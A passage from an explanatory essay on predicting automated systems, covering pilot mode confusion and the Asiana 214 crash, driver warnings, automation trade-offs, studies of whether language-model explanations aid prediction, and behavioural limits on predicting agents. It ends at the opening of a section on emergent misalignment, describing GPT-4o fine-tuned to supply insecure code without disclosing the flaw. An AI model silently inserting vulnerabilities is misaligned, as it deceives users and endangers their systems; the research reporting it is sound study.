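The table's first row measures whether pilots could get the system to do what they wanted on routine tasks, whereas most of the other questions tested whether they knew what it would do or why. The table therefore doesn't show that pilots predict well in normal conditions and badly in rare ones. Takeoff is also a familiar situation. Pilots with service experience had seen the two autothrottle labels many times, but only five of the 20 pilots could predict both. The more likely explanation is that pilots are worse at predicting the system than their smooth handling of it suggests,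 even on ordinary flights, and that this causes trouble only in unusual situations.

Experience did help with some predictions. None of the six trainees could say what the system would do if they asked for too steep a climb, but nine of the 14 experienced pilots could. Judging by the survey, that mode change happens fairly often in service, so pilots have far more chances to learn from it than from an aborted takeoff.

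Sarter and Woods also suspected that the pilots were overconfident, because they had more trouble in the simulator than expected from earlier surveys. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot commented afterwards. The researchers had deliberately chosen situations that cause problems, so the comparison is loose, and the low scores don't measure how much of the whole system pilots misunderstand.

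### Asiana Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft was too high five nautical miles from the runway, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected a mode called flight level change speed, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

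Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it stays switched on but doesn't control airspeed. Roger Cox, who chaired the investigation's operational factors group, explains that HOLD lets pilots change thrust temporarily without disengaging the autothrottle, as they had to in older aircraft. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that the mode had changed.

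At 500 feet the aircraft was at the correct airspeed, 137 knots, but it was still slowing down. The engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when the rate should have been about 700. At about 200 feet the crew realized that they were too low and too slow, but they didn't try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

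The pilot flying had expected the autothrottle to maintain the airspeed. The NTSB found that he misunderstood how the autothrottle worked in the mode he had selected, what happened when he overrode it, and when it would turn back on. His belief came partly from a demonstration during his simulator training. According to the trade publisher Informa Markets, he was astonished to see the autothrottle "waking up" to add thrust when the airspeed got too low.

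The demonstration was accurate. A 777's autothrottle turns itself back on at low speed if pilots have disconnected it completely, but not if it is still connected and in HOLD mode because of flight level change. Most people would assume that a protection that works with the autothrottle off also works with it on. A user makes a similar assumption when they see a model solve multivariable calculus and trust it with single-variable calculus.

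Specialists didn't expect this gap in the protection either. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that a test pilot for the US aviation regulator who had flown the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, had not understood the feature. The head of training at a large 777 operator told investigators that he didn't think it was "widely known at all". One instructor had called the behavior an anomaly, but NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt replied that Boeing had designed the aircraft to work that way.

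Two safeguards might have saved the flight. If both flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have left HOLD and kept the speed at 137 knots. The instructor supervising the pilot loosely followed an informal airline practice of switching both off and then one back on, but the two were never off together. The second safeguard, a low-speed alarm, was poorly suited to the last few hundred feet of a landing because its designers had built it for cruising flight, where a crew has more height and time to recover.

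The wrong prediction was only one part of the failure. The airspeed was displayed throughout, and the crew would have avoided the crash if they had noticed it in time. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, a heavy workload, fatigue and reliance on the automation. It also criticized the crew's communication, their training and their handling of the descent. Still, a pilot who believes the autothrottle is controlling the speed has less reason to watch it, so a wrong prediction can make the pilot less likely to notice a problem.

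### Warnings that drivers forget

Pilots could learn about rare conditions from better manuals and training, but research on cars suggests that drivers may not remember even correct warnings. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the one ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so drivers have to know when to take over.

Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems of Chemnitz University of Technology studied how drivers learn this. In a simulator experiment from Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, 51 people drove the same 56 kilometers of highway three times over six weeks. They all used the same system, but one group had first read a correct description of it, another a description that left out its problems, and the third warnings about extra problems that never occurred.

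By the end, the other two groups' mental models had moved toward that of the correctly informed group. To test whether drivers anticipated trouble, Beggiato gave them a visual task while driving and recorded how much of it they did. Drivers with the correct description cut back on the task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers whose description omitted the problems did so only after meeting each problem once. Drivers given false warnings were already less alert to the supposed problems by the second drive.

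Drivers seem to forget true warnings in the same way as false ones, which are harmless to forget. In the road study, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed new users of a real system. According to the thesis, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance leveled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours of driving. But the limits they had read about and never encountered tended to fade from their mental models.

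Ten uneventful drives are poor evidence that a limit doesn't matter. If a situation comes up on one drive in 100, a driver has about a 90% chance of completing ten drives without encountering it. These drivers also took the same route every time, so some situations may never have had a chance to arise. The study was small, and because it measured mental models with a questionnaire, it doesn't show how a driver who had forgotten a limit would react when it came up.

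In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that users' mental models of the system affected how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. This suggests that telling drivers where the system fails may be more useful than telling them to trust it less.

Warnings also didn't lower drivers' trust in the long run. In Beggiato's simulator experiment, trust rose steadily among drivers who knew about the system's problems beforehand, even though they ran into them. It fell steadily among drivers who had read a description that left the problems out. Beggiato recommends that cars remind drivers of the system's limits from time to time, for example on the dashboard display.

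More recent work on cars has looked at drivers' attention as well as their knowledge. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis, describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found a level similar to manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on. These findings don't measure whether drivers can predict what the car will do, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is unlikely to catch a failure she didn't predict.

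### Whether more automation makes failures worse

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining part harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. These tasks are the most difficult, and the operator gets less practice for them because the machine does the everyday work.

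Asiana's policy fits her argument. The airline told crews to use as much automation as possible, and according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The investigators thought the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added thrust with more practice flying the 777 by hand.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues found that more automation went with better performance and less work while the automation functioned properly, but with worse performance when it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize this result with a saying about trees: the higher they are, the harder they fall. More automation also went with poorer situation awareness, meaning that people knew less about what the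 system was doing.

To compare such different systems, the meta-analysis ranked them by degree of automation. In a hospital, a system might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver the drug. A system ranks higher if it goes further along this sequence or does more at any one step. A higher degree of automation went with better performance when the automation worked (an average correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when people had to take over after it failed (−0.34). Only about half of the studies measured performance after a failure, and their results varied a lot.

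Harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing what to do. For the developer, this is roughly the difference between a chatbot that explains a bug and an agent that decides how to fix it.

Critics doubted that these results apply to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the theory with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators carried out test procedures with an assistance system whose degree of automation varied. More automation did not make operators significantly worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness improved on the researchers' measure. The researchers concluded that the theory "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

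Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most damaging is that the failures occurred in the plant's pressure relief system, while the assistance system kept working and could help operators deal with them. It would not be surprising if more of this help did no harm. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether there was a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures.

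Another objection is that the test of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings did fit the theory, and Wickens and colleagues thought the critics had dismissed those ratings too readily. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a real difference.

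These objections weaken the nuclear plant study as a refutation, but evidence from real workplaces is still missing. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and that they don't know whether the effect occurs there. The meta-analysis also measured how well people coped with failures, not whether they predicted them. Someone who predicted a failure perfectly could still cope badly with it because their skills were rusty.

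### How far the comparison with language models holds

Some of the things that surprise pilots have close parallels in language models. Just as pilots stick to familiar modes, a developer can work for months with a few kinds of request that she knows her agent handles well, and never find out where her mental model is wrong. Feedback can be weak too, since a wrong answer may be as fluent as a right one. An update can change the system without her doing anything. Some agents also have settings that resemble modes, such as whether to ask before running a command, and a user can forget which setting is on.

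But a cockpit system has a fixed set of modes, and its designers can work out what each one will do. They could have determined before the Asiana flight whether the autothrottle would add thrust, even though few pilots knew. A language model's behavior comes from training, and no specification covers every input, so nobody can look up what it will do.

This makes the remedies from aviation harder to apply. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB could call for a simpler design and for training that explained the autothrottle properly. Language model developers can warn users about the weaknesses they know of, but they can't list every weakness, so users are always a little like the drivers whose description of cruise control left out some of its problems. Users also rarely get training like a pilot's, let alone a test in which an instructor deliberately causes problems.

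In other ways, users of language models have it easier. The Asiana crew had seconds to work out what was happening, while a developer can usually read a patch, run tests and undo a change (though agents can also take irreversible actions). Much of what language models do also fits concepts people already have, whereas nobody could infer from everyday concepts that an autothrottle will add thrust when it is off but not when it is in HOLD.

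The fact that trained pilots mispredict a documented system therefore doesn't prove that untrained users must do even worse with an undocumented one. Jamieson and Skraaning regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones, and doubt that anyone can deduce from existing automation experiments how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. If they are right, researchers can use evidence from aviation to identify mistakes that users of language models might make, but not to predict how often they will make them.

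## Whether explanations help people predict new outputs

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and the explanation might help them predict how it will handle other inputs. For example, a developer might use a coding agent's explanation of a bug fix to predict its next patch. Researchers have tested whether explanations help with such predictions, first on small classifiers and more recently on language models. Many of the recent tests use another AI model as the predictor instead of a person, and AI predictors usually gain much more from explanations than people do.

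### How the test works

A person first predicts a system's outputs without explanations, then predicts again with them. The rise in accuracy is the value of the explanations, which researchers call the simulatability gain. Someone who starts at 90% has less room to improve than someone who starts at 60%, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the room that was left:

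normalized gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized gain is the skill formula from earlier, with the predictor's own unaided accuracy in place of the base rate. If explanations raise a person's accuracy from 60% to 70%, her normalized gain is 0.25, because they removed a quarter of her errors.

The test is worthless if the explanation gives away the answer. Suppose a spam filter's explanation for an email lists the suspicious words and puts the chance of spam at 94%. Anyone who reads it can "predict" what the filter did with that email, without learning anything about the next one. Hase and Bansal found that three earlier studies had asked people to predict outputs for the same items that the explanations covered. (One was the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues with questions about pictures.)

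Experimenters can avoid this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. They can also use counterfactual prediction, where they explain the model's output for one input and ask people to predict its output for an edited version of that input.

### Explanations of small classifiers

Hase and Bansal used both designs in 2020 to compare five explanation methods. They tested the methods on two small neural networks. One classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The predictors were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

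A method called LIME listed the features that pushed the output one way or the other, with a weight for each. Anchor gave a rule, such as that the output was very likely when a certain word was present. A third method edited the input step by step until the output flipped, and a fourth showed the most similar case the network had learned from. The fifth combined the other four.

Only two results were clear. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%, and showing similar cases raised accuracy on edited inputs by about 10 points, from an average of 63%. The students rated the combined explanations among the best, but those explanations didn't clearly help them predict. In general, a student's rating of an explanation didn't indicate whether she would predict correctly after reading it.

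Even the two clear results are not very strong evidence. The researchers made 20 comparisons, one for each combination of method, data type and design, and about one in 20 would look this clear by chance if no method worked. Students also always got the explanations in the second round, after they had already seen the same material. But the study was too small to rule out real benefits from the other methods. For LIME on the income data, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 2 points to 20.

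One of their examples shows how an explanation can fail to apply even to a similar input. The network had rated a review positive, and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made this rating likely. In the edited review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and a few other words changed too. The rule didn't apply to reviews without "bittersweet", so it didn't help students predict the new rating. The network rated the edited review negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions made with the various explanations were right.

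Explanations can also be wrong about the system, and users usually can't tell. Baer and colleagues tested how much this matters in their preregistered study of 200 people, published in March 2026. Each item was a jagged line, and the simulated AI classified it by whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The explanation highlighted part of the line. It showed people where to look, but not whether they would find a peak or a valley there, so it didn't leak the answer. The researchers varied how much of the highlighting covered the right stretch:

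| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People given explanations that were 70% correct did barely better than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. It is unclear from the study whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real or due to chance.

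Some people learned to use the explanations and others didn't, a difference the averages hide. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of 51 people scored at least 80%, while many others stayed close to 50%. With 70% overlap or less, nobody scored above 75%, yet about four in ten people in those groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Nine of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct highlighting described the wrong pattern afterwards, much like the participants who predicted social media feeds well using the wrong rule. The study also shows that an explanation can be mostly right about a system and still be almost useless for predicting it. Everyone in the study saw some kind of explanation, so it doesn't measure how much even a perfect one helps.

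### When language models explain themselves

Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted counterfactual prediction to language models that explain their answers in ordinary sentences. A model answers a question and explains why, and a predictor uses the explanation to predict how it would answer a related question written by a language model. Chen and colleagues found that explanations often led to wrong predictions, and that more plausible explanations were no more reliable. But they measured accuracy only when predictors had an explanation, so their results can't show how much the explanations improved predictions, if at all.

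Two studies from early 2026 compared predictions made with and without explanations, and both reported that explanations help. The first, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), included people and used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a question and predicted its answer to a changed version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

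People's accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that rise may come from considering the question a second time.

How well they predicted depended far more on how the question had changed than on whether they had an explanation:

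| How the question changed | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A different quantifier, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
| A supporting fact or two added | 76% | 82% |
| A synonym or broader term for a key word | 76% | 80% |
| An assumption behind the question reversed | 36% | 40% |
| A follow-up question written by a language model (average of three sets) | 53% | 53% |

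People predicted GPT-4's answers well when a question was only lightly edited, since they could usually assume the answer would stay the same. When the edit reversed an assumption, they did worse than random guessing, and an explanation of the original answer hardly helped. One participant noted that the new question changed one of the conditions the explanation depended on, and was not sure what GPT-4 would answer.

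Some explanations made predictions worse. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a persuasive detail led the participant to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

The second study, by Mayne and colleagues, was much larger and had more positive results, but all of its predictors were AI models. In it, 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read short profiles, answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave, and explained their answers. Five AI models then predicted each model's answer for another profile from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features.

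Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. This is a normalized gain of 0.11 to 0.37, so the best explanations eliminated about a third of the predictors' errors.

Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma they gave GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Some of the other cases may have been hard to predict anyway, because the definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation.

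### Why AI predictors gain more than people

Researchers often call an AI model that takes the person's place in these tests a simulator. Simulators are cheap, and Mayne and colleagues could hardly have asked people to make hundreds of thousands of predictions. The normalized gains below come from different tasks, so they are only a rough comparison:

| Study | Predictor | Without explanations | With explanations | Normalized gain |
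|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal, LIME on income data | People | 71% | 82% | 0.38 |
| Hase and Bansal, similar cases, edited inputs | People | 63% | 73% | 0.26 |
| Hong and Roth, GPT-4's explanations | People | 61% | 63% | 0.05 |
| Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2's explanations | AI models | 73% | 82% | 0.35 |
| Mayne and colleagues, Qwen 3 0.6B's explanations | AI models | 66% | 70% | 0.11 |

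The two largest gains for people are the best of the many comparisons Hase and Bansal made, and both involve small classifiers. The table's only human result for language models is close to zero.

Hong and Roth also ran their test with two AI predictors. Explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions people also answered, AI and human predictions matched only about 60% of the time, even though there were two possible answers. The AI predictors could apparently decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often once they had an explanation.

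AI predictors also sometimes wrongly expect a model's answer to change, a habit that explanations happen to reduce. When the answer stayed the same for the second profile, Mayne and colleagues' predictors expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, and 12% to 20% with one. The two strongest predictors made this error least often and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. The volunteers who usually assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its answer also made this error less often, so explanations had less to correct.

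Reading any sensible reason for the answer also provided most of the benefit, even if a different model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements produced 88% to 95% of the normalized gain, depending on the model family. A model's own explanation was consistently a little better, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

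Hong and Roth (2026) found something similar in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a follow-up with only AI predictors. They gave three small language models questions about a passage of text and had GPT-5 mini predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Explanations that the models wrote after answering added only about 3 to 4.5 points, while the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering added 18 to 24. But much of the gain remained when the predictor read one model's reasoning and predicted a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 added 24 points for predicting Llama 3 and an average of 18 for predicting the other two.

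In one example, the predictor had to say how a model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which helped because it showed that the question had no answer. That fact is about the passage, so it wouldn't help anyone predict what the model will do with a different one.

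*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) showed that simulators often don't need an explanation to predict a model's outputs. The simulators were language models asked to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that identified professions from biographies. Half of the test items were ones the classifier got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the categories.

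A simulator that scores 70% must have given the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Balancing the test items, as Hase and Bansal also did, is therefore not enough if the predictor tends to make the same mistakes as the system. Explanations raised most simulators' scores only slightly, and the gains were clearest for categories that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

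Hiding the category names behind labels like "Class_1" stops a simulator from answering from general knowledge, but an explanation can still leak information by revealing which label stands for which category. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that revealed only this mapping. It beat every real explanation of the same type, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

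These two problems distort the results in opposite directions. Explanations look less useful than they are if simulators can already solve the task, and more useful if they leak the answer. The findings of Poché and colleagues therefore don't cancel the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured, which are relative to what the predictors could do unaided. Poché and colleagues also tested only fairly small simulators that didn't reason before answering. But their results do mean that we can't treat a simulator's score as a measure of what a person would learn from the explanation.

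### Explanations of surprising behavior

The most negative recent results come from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers looked for unexpected behavior in language models' responses to prompts, most of them written by real users, and identified its causes by editing the prompts and sampling new responses. The predictors, again all AI models, had to say whether a particular edit would change the behavior.

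The researchers used tens of thousands of these investigations to train two models to explain their own behavior. The resulting explanations helped weak predictors, but they misled strong ones by confidently describing the effects of specific edits and often getting them wrong. (Three tools that read a model's internal activations gave a strong predictor no help either.)

This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who tested different behavior and used ordinary explanations from models without this training. When a model judges a typical patient profile, a sensible-sounding reason is often close to the real one, which would explain why another model's explanation works nearly as well. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately chose behavior that was hard to predict, where the obvious reason is more likely to be wrong. Users also need explanations most for this kind of behavior, because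 they can often predict ordinary behavior without one.

### From an edited input to a new task

Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, to explain a script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite its parameter names, the function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The researchers' explanation was that the names "max" and "min" caused the error.

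Suppose the developer reads this explanation and uses it to make three predictions:

1. If she renames the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma will get the range right. This is correct, since Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses after that change.
2. If she keeps the names but adds a comment saying what the parameters really do, Gemma will also get it right. This seems to follow just as naturally, but Gemma still got the range wrong about 73% of the time.
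3. If she asks for a security review of code with plain, accurate names, Gemma will do it well. Imagine that the code has a flaw in which one file passes unchecked input to another, and that Gemma misses it because it considers each file separately.

The third case is invented, but it is consistent with the explanation. The explanation correctly identified the cause of one mistake, but the developer mistakenly treated it as a list of everything that makes Gemma fail. She can't learn about weaknesses that only show up in security reviews from an explanation of a bug fix.

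The available measurements also suggest that explanations help less as the new case differs more from the one explained. Using one model's explanations, Mayne and colleagues tested profiles that differed in up to five features, and the normalized gain shrank as the number of differences grew. Even the profiles that differed most involved the same question about the same kind of person. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts of a method for training models to write reasoning that reflects what drives their answers. The method gained 35 points on questions with a hint planted in the prompt, but only 2 points on more general questions.

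The designers of these tests have a good reason to stay close to the original input. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, people need to know both that the model compares weights and what it thinks a dollar bill weighs. Mayne and colleagues avoid such distant questions because these test knowledge of the model's beliefs as well as the quality of its explanation.

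That makes the test cleaner, but it leaves out knowledge that people need to predict behavior on a novel task. Before a security review, the developer has to predict what the agent knows about security as well as how it reasons. A gain on edited inputs is therefore evidence that explanations help with new inputs of a familiar kind, but very weak evidence that they help with new types of task. None of these studies had people use explanations from one type of task to predict a system's behavior on another. Until a study does, the developer would probably learn more from a few trial reviews of code with known flaws than from explanations of bug fixes.

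## Why new settings surprise even specialists

A few trial reviews would give the developer some direct evidence about her agent's security work, but the specialists who build and test AI systems can gather far more. They can run a system thousands of times, record everything it does, and draw on research that most users have never heard of. New settings still surprise them, partly because even extensive observation of a system in one environment doesn't establish what it will do in another.

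### When two sets of beliefs fit the same behavior

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer from an AI system's behavior. They describe the system as if it had a world model (a set of beliefs about what causes what) and always chose the best action according to that model, without claiming that this is what happens inside it. The observer sees the system's choices and their results, but not the world model. Two different world models can produce identical behavior in the environment she has observed but different choices elsewhere.

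Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Out of every 100 patients, 40 have healthy blood pressure. The AI has learned correctly how many recover:

| | Patients | Recover on A | Recover on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Unhealthy blood pressure | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The AI chooses B, as anyone who has watched it would predict. Suppose doctors now use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The second drug changes nothing for the 40 patients whose blood pressure was already healthy. But nobody has seen how the other 60 respond to A or B when their blood pressure is healthy.

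Under one possible world model, 40 of those 60 would now recover on B and none on A. The totals would be 80 recoveries on B and 20 on A, so the AI would keep choosing B. Under another, all 60 would recover on A and none on B. The totals would be 80 on A and 40 on B, so the AI would switch to A. Both world models fit everything the AI has done so far, so the observer can't tell which one describes the AI.

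Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. To rule out A, she has to show that B would look better to the AI even if none of the unfamiliar patients recovered on B and all of them recovered on A:

(familiar patients who recover on B) − (familiar patients who recover on A + all unfamiliar patients) > 0

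In the example, this is 40 − (20 + 60) = −40, so she can't rule out A. The same test for B gives 20 − (40 + 60) = −80, so she can't rule out B either, and the AI isn't even weakly predictable.

Suppose instead that 80 of the 100 patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, and that half of them recover on A and all of them on B, as before. The test gives 80 − (40 + 20) = 20, so the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A. Suppose there is also a treatment C, on which 70 of the 80 recover. C also beats A, by at least 10 patients, but B could be up to 10 patients worse than C or up to 30 better. The AI is then weakly but not strongly predictable, because the observer knows it will avoid A but not whether it will choose B or C.

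The AI was more predictable only because the new condition, healthy blood pressure, had already been common in the old environment. By the same reasoning, the bug-fixing record of the developer's agent is evidence of how it will use email only if the agent had access to email while fixing those bugs.

Watching an AI in several environments also helps, since each one rules out some of the world models it might have. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't rule out any decision, however long she has watched, if the AI learns that something about its patients has changed and she has no idea how it will interpret the change.

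These results rest on assumptions that make the observer's task easier in some ways. She has unlimited data, she knows what the AI is trying to achieve, and the AI knows exactly what each treatment does in the old environment. If the AI's beliefs about the old environment might be slightly wrong, the worst case in the original example is that B falls 55 patients behind A, rather than 40. If the AI is pursuing some stand-in for recovery, and the observer doesn't know how closely the two are related, she can't rule anything out.

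But the results also cover every world model that fits the data, however far-fetched. A doctor would probably find it absurd that correcting patients' blood pressure could make all of them recover on A and none on B. If the AI learned from the same medical literature, she has good reason to expect it to keep choosing B. So the theorems limit what an observer can be certain of, not how often she will guess right. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about cause and effect can narrow the range of possible decisions, which they think makes it important to infer a system's world model or design it deliberately. People routinely rely on such assumptions, including human projection, and the accuracy of their predictions depends on how accurate the assumptions are.

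### Predicting one attempt instead of the average

An observer who knew a language model's tendencies perfectly would still face another problem, which is that the model can do different things when it gets the same task twice. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by having a model attempt each task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

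Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. The researchers define error incoherence as variance divided by error, so it is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are completely inconsistent.

Consider two invented agents that both succeed on 80% of their attempts at a set of ten tasks. The first always fails the same two tasks. The second fails each of the ten about one time in five. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, their figures are:

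| | Always fails the same two tasks | Fails each task one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² (average per task) | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance (average per task) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error incoherence | 0 | 0.80 |
| Best possible accuracy in predicting single attempts | 100% | 80% |
| Best possible skill over the base rate | 1 | 0 |
| Best possible Brier score | 0 | 0.16 |

A person who has studied the first agent can predict every attempt correctly. With the second, she can do no better than predict success every time, or an 80% chance of success if she is giving probabilities. She can predict its average over the next thousand attempts very accurately and still be unable to tell which ones will succeed. Developers choosing a model for millions of users mostly need the average. A developer about to run an agent on her code base needs to know about one attempt, and a low score at predicting single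 attempts doesn't always mean that she has misunderstood the agent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, real software bugs and questions about AI safety, and the models usually attempted each one at least 30 times. For every model and type of task, errors were less consistent on questions where the model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

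Question difficulty can't fully explain this, even though models reason longer about harder questions. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, those that ran longer than the median for that question had considerably more incoherent errors than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. But this doesn't show that longer reasoning makes errors inconsistent. When the researchers let models reason more, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps when a model's reasoning goes wrong, it both runs longer and reaches a different answer each time.

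The results on model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, consistent error (bias) shrank much faster than random error (variance), so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

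Larger models can still be easier to predict overall, because incoherence is only a share of the error, and the error itself shrank as the Qwen3 models grew. A model that fails at random 2% of the time is easier to predict than one that fails 30% of the time in a partly regular way, since a prediction of success will be right 98% of the time. But learning from the failures does get harder, as it did for players of the assembly-line game when Marvin's errors were scattered.

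Combining several attempts removes much of the randomness. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over groups of up to 32 attempts, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. But an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. The researchers also point out that their method needs tasks with a clear right answer, so it is of little use for measuring conduct. The models they tested are well behind current ones, so the exact trends may no longer hold.

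The experiments compared shorter and longer reasoning, but did not compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks. An agent may well take longer on the first security review a developer gives it than on its usual bug fix, though. If so, she has to predict its behavior without a track record for that task, and the result may also be more random.

### Emergent misalignment

Specialists can forecast quite well how a larger language model's average error in predicting text will change before they train it, because that error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size, training data or computing power. But this forecast of capability is little help in predicting how the model will behave. Even in Hägele and colleagues' toy experiment, where training error followed such a curve closely, researchers couldn't have learned from the curve alone that bias was shrinking faster than variance.

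Bigger surprises have come from model behavior, and the best known is emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) first reported it, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, examined it further. The researchers gave GPT-4o additional training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect.

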